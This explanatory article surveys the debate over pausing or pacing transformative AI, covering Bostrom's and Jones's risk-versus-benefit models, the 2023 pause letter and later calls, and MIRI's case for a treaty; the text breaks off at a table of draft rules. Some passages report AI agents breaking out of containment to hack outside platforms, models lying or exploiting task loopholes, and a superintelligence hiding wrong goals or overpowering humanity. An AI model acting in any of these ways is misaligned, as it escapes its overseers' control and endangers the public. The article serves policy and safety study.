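# Whether to delay transformative AI: lives, risk and the balance of power

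## What a delay is and what is at stake

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it. Many of the people involved expect it to cure diseases and make the world far richer, but many of them also fear that it could escape human control or let a small group dominate everyone else. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of leading AI companies have argued over whether to pause, slow or continue its development. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much safer the technology would become with a few more years of research, and partly about values, because much of the harm from waiting would fall on people alive today.

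### The terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which defined it in 2016 as, roughly, AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer definition lists three kinds of system, any one of which would qualify: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in creating a technology that drives such a transition; AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, as of 2016, for about what it costs to hire people; and AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, powerful enough to drive the transition itself. Only the effect on the world counts, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Because readers tend to underestimate how large an effect the term implies, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of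 human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. There is no settled threshold for it. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call the term nebulous and propose a test that an AI passes when it matches a well-educated adult across ten equally weighted areas of cognition, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out economic impact, so AGI could exist for some time before it transformed anything, and a narrower system could transform society without being AGI. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual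 work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does not distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence because his conclusions about timing do not depend on the distinction.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Journalists sometimes define it instead as making sure that a system does what is best for humans, as The Indian Express did. The two can differ, because a system that faithfully carries out its developer's intentions will also carry out bad ones. Solving alignment in the first sense would therefore leave open the question of who gives the system its orders.

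Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. In its full form, as Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe it in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system would design and build its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had not reached that point when it published their account in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May and could beat skilled researchers at running an experiment with a fixed goal, but people still chose most of the goals. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year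 earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. If that is right, a month of delay now holds back more capability than it did a year ago.

### Kinds of delay

A delay is any deliberate choice that makes transformative AI arrive, or reach its users, later than it otherwise would. A pause is a delay in which specified development stops for a time. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) describes other kinds, including slowing overall progress, moving people and money from riskier projects to other work, and halting particular categories of research until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Some measures intended for other purposes also slow AI. Bostrom mentions restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

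Bostrom divides pauses proper into three cases by who does the pausing. In the first, a developer ahead of its competitors uses some or all of its lead for extra precautions. (A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next.) This kind of pause needs no law or inspectors and ends once a competitor catches up, which makes it hard to abuse but also short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reported. He gave those figures on 30 November 2026 while announcing that Anthropic would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, which is roughly this type of delay.

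A government moratorium can last longer than any company's lead because it binds every company under that government. Bostrom expects it to add bureaucracy, encourage military development and risk outlasting its purpose. He thinks officials who adopt a ban on technical grounds are more likely to lift it than politicians who adopt one in response to a mass movement against AI. A government could instead allow development to proceed whenever a system meets safety standards. Bostrom grants that this might be better in theory, but doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough.

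An international prohibition would keep the work from moving abroad, as it can under a national one. It needs verification, but stricter verification leaves fewer places where development could resume if the ban turned out to be a mistake. Bostrom also worries that the enforcement system could gradually lead to global totalitarianism. He is more hopeful about a modest version in which the United States and China, closely matched in AI development, both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle.

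Another type of delay is a limit on speed, which people in the industry now call pacing. It means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) stresses that training and technical progress would continue. Limits could apply, for example, to the computing power that goes into a model or to the use of AI inside companies to improve AI. A company could set such limits for itself, a legislature could write them into law, and states could agree on them by treaty, so pacing can fall under any of Bostrom's three cases.

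The stage at which a delay falls also matters. A delay can postpone the development of more capable systems or the deployment of one that already exists. Bostrom calls the time until AGI is technically ready Phase 1 and any deliberate wait after that Phase 2. He expects a wait in Phase 2 to improve safety more, because researchers could then examine the real system and not just its weaker predecessors. But a system can do damage before its release. The Indian Express recounts that in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents still under test broke out of containment, reached the internet and spent months hacking outside platforms. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Keeping a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from the public therefore does little to slow the development of more capable models if the company goes on using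 it internally.

### Benefits, catastrophe and power

The most obvious harm of a delay is that people go without whatever the technology would have given them. Bostrom starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, about 7 million people die during a six-week delay and about 31 million during a six-month one. These figures are upper limits on the lives lost by waiting, because advanced AI would prevent only some of those deaths, and Bostrom notes that new treatments must pass clinical trials and then take more time to reach people on a large scale. The actual number depends on how many lives the technology would save and how soon after its arrival, and both are guesses. The effect of a delay on poverty is uncertain for the same reasons, and also depends on who receives the new wealth.

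But transformative AI could also cause a catastrophe, including an existential one, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The Indian Express reported that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of its own models behaving in unintended and harmful ways as "low", up from "very low". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about future systems and the second is about existing models.

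Each year of delay adds to background risk, which is the danger from events such as pandemics or wars that advanced AI might have helped to prevent. Launching advanced AI carries transition risk, a one-off danger of catastrophe. A delay reduces transition risk only if somebody uses the time to make the launch safer.

A delay can also change who ends up with power. Concentration of power means a small group gains control over decisions that used to need the cooperation of many. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey, and AI might do the work of all of them. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. Milder cases do not require superintelligence. Anthropic warns that AI could serve authoritarian surveillance of whole populations once its development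 is substantially automated, even while humans still set the direction. There is also a worry that the first state to build transformative AI could dictate terms to the others. Any delay that binds only some developers changes the odds of these outcomes.

A policy can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Suppose a government forbids companies to train larger models for two years but exempts its armed forces. The commercial race stops, and alignment researchers outside the military get two years to study the models they have, which may well lower the risk of catastrophe. Patients wait longer for any cures the civilian models would have found. The armed forces and the politicians who command them now control the country's most advanced AI, and they face less public scrutiny than the companies did. Bostrom lists this exemption among the ways a pause could backfire, since it could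 make a coup easier. He adds that the military might be worse at alignment, which could undo part of the policy's safety gain.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

For years hardly anyone proposed such measures, even among people who thought AI might kill everyone. Grace wrote in December 2022 that her colleagues tended to dismiss the idea because they feared that the most careful developers would slow down and lose an arms race to reckless ones, or because they thought worldwide coordination was hopeless. She replied that such restraint is common, and cited human cloning, geoengineering and the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised for themselves.

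The first prominent public call for a pause came three months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The proposal was narrower than its reputation suggests, because other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market, as the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on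 Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign, and no leading developer paused. According to The Indian Express, critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study the present harms of AI, said the signatories had focused on hypothetical threats and ignored the misuse already under way. Amodei objected in 2026 that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

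Later calls went further. In September 2025 the institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which now has 134,015 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares asked in their book for a global ban covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. By 2026 AI companies were also calling for delay. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and within days Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* that others, including the technology investor David Sacks, questioned his motives. The executives had agreed only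 on slowing down, and in November Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Four positions

People who want to go ahead soon argue that those now dying of disease and old age have so much to gain that only a modest delay, if any, is justified. Supporters of a halt until safety is shown argue that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life, so developers must prove their systems safe before building them. Advocates of slowing without stopping think developers can make the risk small if capabilities grow no faster than the means of controlling them. People who want to keep the lead over rivals think the worst outcome is an authoritarian state getting transformative AI first, so they accept a delay only if it leaves their own side ahead.

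Few people hold any of these positions in its pure form. Bostrom would hurry towards AGI and then wait briefly before deploying it. Amodei wants a slower pace and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, on Bostrom's reading, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

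## The case for going ahead soon

The argument for going ahead soon begins with the 170,000 people who die each day. Nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine improves radically. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when it should arrive if the aim is to give people alive today the longest and best lives. He takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves later generations for another paper.

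### Surgery and Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics sometimes use, because a person who declines to play Russian roulette stays alive. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up over time. The operation might kill the patient, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is now, whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available and how long the patient is likely to survive without it.

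His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk every year and never aged would live 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

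(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is so high because people stand to gain 35 times what they stand to lose. At a 50% risk, an immediate launch gives an average of 700 years, made up of an even chance of 1,400 and an even chance of nothing.

The same comparison can include quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly risk of dying before the launch and after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. A launch then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when x is less than 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). If life became twice as good, the limit on x would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%.

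Bostrom considers his assumptions cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent the accidents and infections that kill healthy 20-year-olds. He adds that x is the risk of everyone dying. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable x.

However, few people want superintelligence never to be built. A patient who would choose a dangerous operation over no operation may still prefer to wait a year for a better surgeon.

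### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model keeps the two life expectancies and lets the risk of catastrophe fall while people wait. It has five quantities:

- t* is the delay, in years from now, that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year gives r = 0.105.
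- m₀ is the yearly risk of dying before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly risk of dying after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.

A person's expected remaining years have two parts. The first is the time lived before the launch at time t. The second is the 1,400 years after it, multiplied by the chance of still being alive at that point and by the chance that the launch goes well:

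E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

Setting the derivative of this expression to zero gives the best launch time:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

The formula can be read as a rule for when to stop waiting. Another year of safety work makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die during that year who would have survived the launch. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk falls 10% a year, that is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. At that point, one more year would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of the population would die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived the launch, so the loss is also about 2% of the population.

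A risk that starts at 20% takes about eight months to fall to the balancing point, and one that starts at 50% takes about 9.4 years. A starting risk of 5% is already below that point, so on these figures any delay shortens lives on average. The table gives the best delay for other combinations.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
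| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper's own table prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls 1% a year, but the formula gives 31.)

The top row is the go/no-go model again, in which waiting makes nothing safer. Delay then only means more deaths, so people should launch at once unless the risk exceeds 97%. If safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful. In a more elaborate version, where research speeds up once AGI exists, the best pauses also tend to be short, and they come at the end.

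A short delay can still leave a great deal of risk. In the 10% row, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still nearly one in five, whether it started at 20% or at 95%. The surgery comparison makes that risk easier to accept, because patients do agree to operations with similar odds, but they do so when they would otherwise die within months, while the average person in the model has 40 years left.

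### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The basic model values a year of life in the year 3000 as highly as next year. Many people care less about their distant future, and a discount rate represents this by giving later years less value. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 people can expect now are worth about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people have now, rather than 35 times as much. Without any safety progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom does not highlight the 44% figure, but it follows from his discounted model, which is why his table for a 3% rate has "never" for a 50% risk with no safety progress.

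If life would be better after the launch, that favours launching sooner, because every year of waiting is a year of the worse kind of life. But even if life became infinitely good, people with a 3% discount rate and a risk falling 10% a year should still wait until the risk was down to about 34%, because a careless launch could deprive them of that life altogether. Discounting always favours delay when life would only become longer, but it becomes a reason to hurry when life would also become much better.

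People are also risk-averse about how long they live. Few would flip a coin that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, even though the bet leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom represents this with a standard utility function in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. Its curvature is 0.26, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life. The next table adds the adjustments one at a time, with risk again falling 10% a year.

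| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

These changes are moderate, and Bostrom concludes that the adjustments do not overturn the basic result. That is right for the 10% row, but the answer is much less stable when safety work is slower. If the risk starts at 50% and falls only 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once, but adding a 3% discount rate alone makes the best delay 29 years. With a starting risk of 95%, the same discount rate lengthens the best delay from 31 years to 93. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the risk is close to certain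 and that alignment research is nowhere near reducing it. Under those beliefs, Bostrom's model gives a very long delay or, with discounting and no progress at all, a permanent ban. The model therefore does not refute their position, and much of the disagreement comes down to p₀ and r, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Priority for the worse off

An average over the whole population hides conflicts of interest. A healthy 25-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch and will probably live to benefit from it, but an 85-year-old probably will not. People who are poor or in constant pain have less to lose if the launch goes badly and more to gain if it goes well. Bostrom infers that, if people think only of themselves, the old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable now.

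Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If they are right, policy should give extra weight to the people whom delay would hurt most, and the best launch date is earlier than the one in the tables. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, although their being younger narrows the gap.

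It is less clear whether old people count as badly off, since they have few years left but have already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. He thinks it makes more sense to look at the total length of a life, or at how much of it remains, and in rich countries both tend to favour an earlier launch.

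The opposite conclusion follows from what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune while living far beyond that age adds little. On that view, a failed launch mainly threatens the young, who could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had, so the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

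That study shows that old people value staying alive, but it also counts against the assumption that life after the launch would be twice as good. People who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health are rating their present life, even in hospital, at least eleven-twelfths as good as a healthy one. A doubling would have to come from something other than health, such as wealth or freedom from work.

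Bostrom thinks concern for relatives makes little difference to the outcome, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one to help their grandparents.

### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Transformative AI might bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how great a risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists express as a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

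In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Regulators in the United States value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life, which is roughly six times average yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore adds 10% to consumption, while the 1% risk of extinction brings an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption, so society should continue. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

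When γ is 1, society should stop using the AI after 40 years. By then people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. Since doubling the yearly risk can change the answer from 40 years to none, the model is of little use for deciding how long to run the AI while the true risk is unknown.

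In his second model, extinction risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI, so no yearly figure is needed. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, growth rises to 10% or, in an extreme case, everyone becomes infinitely rich overnight. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average.

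| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, lives of 200 years | Infinite wealth, lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because, at a γ of exactly 1, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. In the lower rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already fairly comfortable have little to gain from more money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers extinction risk that builds up gradually and also finds very little tolerance for it once γ exceeds 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

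Longer lives change the result because people would then be giving up some chance of surviving this year for a better chance of surviving every later year. Rising incomes don't make that trade less attractive, since what people gain is also life. The effect is much larger if Jones discounts the future less. With infinite wealth and a γ of 2, the lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double in length.

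So the case for accepting a large risk rests mostly on medicine. For γ of 2 or 3, greater wealth alone would support going ahead only if the risk were a few per cent at most. Jones points out that the argument from wealth is stronger for the poor, because an extra dollar is worth more to them, which gives them a reason to gamble that the rich don't have. This fits Bostrom's argument from priority.

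Jones's model has no option to wait for a safer system, though he mentions that waiting could be the best choice while the risk can still be lowered. Tom Houlden added that option in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he reported that a pause is best in some cases. The value of life also supports heavy spending on safety, whatever the launch date. People who want to go ahead soon for the sake of those alive today should therefore support such spending too. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person.

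### Would people really live that long?

The 97% in the go/no-go result depends on the 1,400-year life expectancy. Bostrom shows that if superintelligence didn't affect ageing and added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. He regards that as still fairly high, and it is for a choice between launching now and never launching. The effect on timing is larger. With a life expectancy of 60 years after launch and risk falling 10% a year, his formula gives a balancing point of about 6% instead of 19%. A starting risk of 20% would then call for a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months.

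The model also overstates how many people die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many of the deaths in the early years. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% a year, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Using the actual rate in the formula again lowers the balancing point to about 6%, and the wait from a 20% starting risk is again roughly a decade, this time without reducing the 1,400 years. The 97% figure doesn't change, since it depends only on the averages. But the claim that existing people should wait only a few months at such a level of risk no longer holds.

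A further assumption is that the benefits arrive at once and reach everyone. Many of the world's poorest people already die of illnesses that doctors know how to treat, so discovering a cure does not guarantee that they will get it. If rejuvenation came first to the rich, the argument from priority for the worse off would be much weaker. Bostrom considers who would benefit most only where it bears on timing. His models also have only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long and good life for everyone. They leave out the possibility that the AI works just as its owners intend and puts everyone else at their mercy.

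Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without AGI or with narrower AI, would change his answer. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might do best to put off AGI for 50 years, because about as many people would die during the whole wait as now die in ten years. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. People who expect medicine to keep advancing without AGI would therefore expect to lose the least from delay.

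### The deal that kills 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom allows that the probability of doom could also stand for the share of the population a launch is expected to kill. Critics argue that if launching is the better choice under the go/no-go model when there is a 97% chance that everyone dies, it must also be the better choice when it is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call the second launch monstrous, yet it is arguably better than the first, because the survivors could have children and carry on what humanity has built, whereas the first would probably leave nobody.

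Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise. It leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, which is why he went on to more complicated versions. He also thought there could be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same. A lottery that gives everyone equal odds still leaves some people dead and others living for centuries, which matters to anyone who cares about equal outcomes.

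The first part of this reply is fair about the number, but the later models also add up the prospects of separate individuals, so they too treat a shared risk of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of the same fraction of people. With risk aversion included, a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 21%. The equivalent deal would kill 1.7 billion people. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is also hard to apply here, because particular people decide to launch, knowing the risk. Valuing equality would mean preferring a gamble in which everyone dies together to one that spares some people, and few people want to accept that.

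Jones also explicitly treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population in his model, because either gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, and that this would justify lower limits on acceptable risk than his.

### What people want

Years of life, even adjusted for quality, leave out much that people care about. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He doubts that they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He thinks most would find the question crazy. A defender of the model could say that these people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström objects that this is the kind of paternalism that might kill the people it is supposed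 to help. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Häggström's prediction is a guess rather than a survey result, and people often turn down an unfamiliar medical treatment in the abstract but accept it once they are ill. Still, those who would take the risk on other people's behalf seem to bear the burden of proof. The coin flip in Bostrom's discussion suggests how reluctant people are to stake the life they have on a longer one, and a curvature of 0.26 captures only part of that reluctance. In his model, a person with that curvature and no discounting would still accept a risk of about 93% for the 1,400 years if the alternative were no launch.

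When other readers raised similar objections, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it is worth working through separately. He thinks the wish that humanity should not end belongs in the analysis he has postponed. On the surgery comparison, he noted that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that weighing the trade-offs can inform it. The paper states that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

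Some of that caution disappeared as the argument spread. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2026) mentioned in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that slowing down might make sense at the very end, but he headed his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

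## The case for halting until safety is shown

Bostrom's models can justify a very dangerous launch but not a hopeless one, and Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that launching a superintelligence built with today's methods would be hopeless. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think that losing control of superhuman AI is the default outcome.

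### From training to extinction

The case for halting starts from how developers make AI. An automatic process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until a modern system performs well; programmers do not write its behaviour line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's governance team, explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the result is largely opaque even to its makers. Nobody can say with confidence why a system made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

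So nobody can set such a system's goals by hand. In a short version of the argument that appears in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review*, the blogger Scott Alexander says developers have only added superficial tendencies to comply and have trusted that the systems are too dumb for mistakes to matter much.

AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of its other activities. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict with it to be as one-sided as a chess game between a person and a modern chess program.

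Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. With superintelligence, the hardest alignment problems may appear only once systems are so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure. The first attempt would then have to succeed, using methods nobody had been able to test under real conditions.

Scher and colleagues support the early part of this argument with evidence from existing models. Users can still trick them into producing output their developers tried to prevent, and some models lie or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite being trained not to. This is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the unintended goals of a stronger system would be lethal. Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity,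 and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

Someone can be nearly certain of doom only if they are nearly certain of every step in the argument for it. Suppose they think it 90% likely that training will leave a superintelligence with goals nobody chose. Given that, they think it 90% likely that those goals would turn it against people, 90% likely that it would then win, and 90% likely that nobody would fix the problem beforehand. Multiplying these probabilities gives an overall risk of 66%, which is far from certainty but still much higher than most people would accept.

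### Why 10% might be enough

Scher and colleagues think that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They point out that other industries take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

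The comparison with a nuclear power station is a little unfair, because AI might cure ageing. But under Bostrom's own formula, waiting is also the better choice at a 10% risk, once the formula uses the actual death rate. If safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is nearly five years, and no other pace of safety work would make it longer than about six. The formula supports the decades of delay that MIRI has in mind only if the risk starts much higher.

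### Why no country has a long enough lead

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, takes a more moderate position. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the group's order of preference. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. It should then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down too.

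Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei seems to think the right domestic choices could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. He welcomes Anthropic's six-week postponement but estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

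In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Kokotajlo explained why the work would take so long. A clever AI with the wrong goals may realise this and hide it, so developers cannot simply test for the fault and fix it. Methods may also change several times between current systems and superintelligence, and after any change researchers might have to stop, reassess and start training again. Safety features may themselves take time to build. He thinks a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. A few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people, but someone would first have to make those AIs trustworthy.

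A national lead is too short for any of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a company in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Kokotajlo points out that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American pause would also slow China. The pause might then last longer than six months, but hardly ten years.

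### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues therefore wrote a draft treaty, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. It limits the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Computing power is easier to police, because inspectors can measure it and few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes.

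| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
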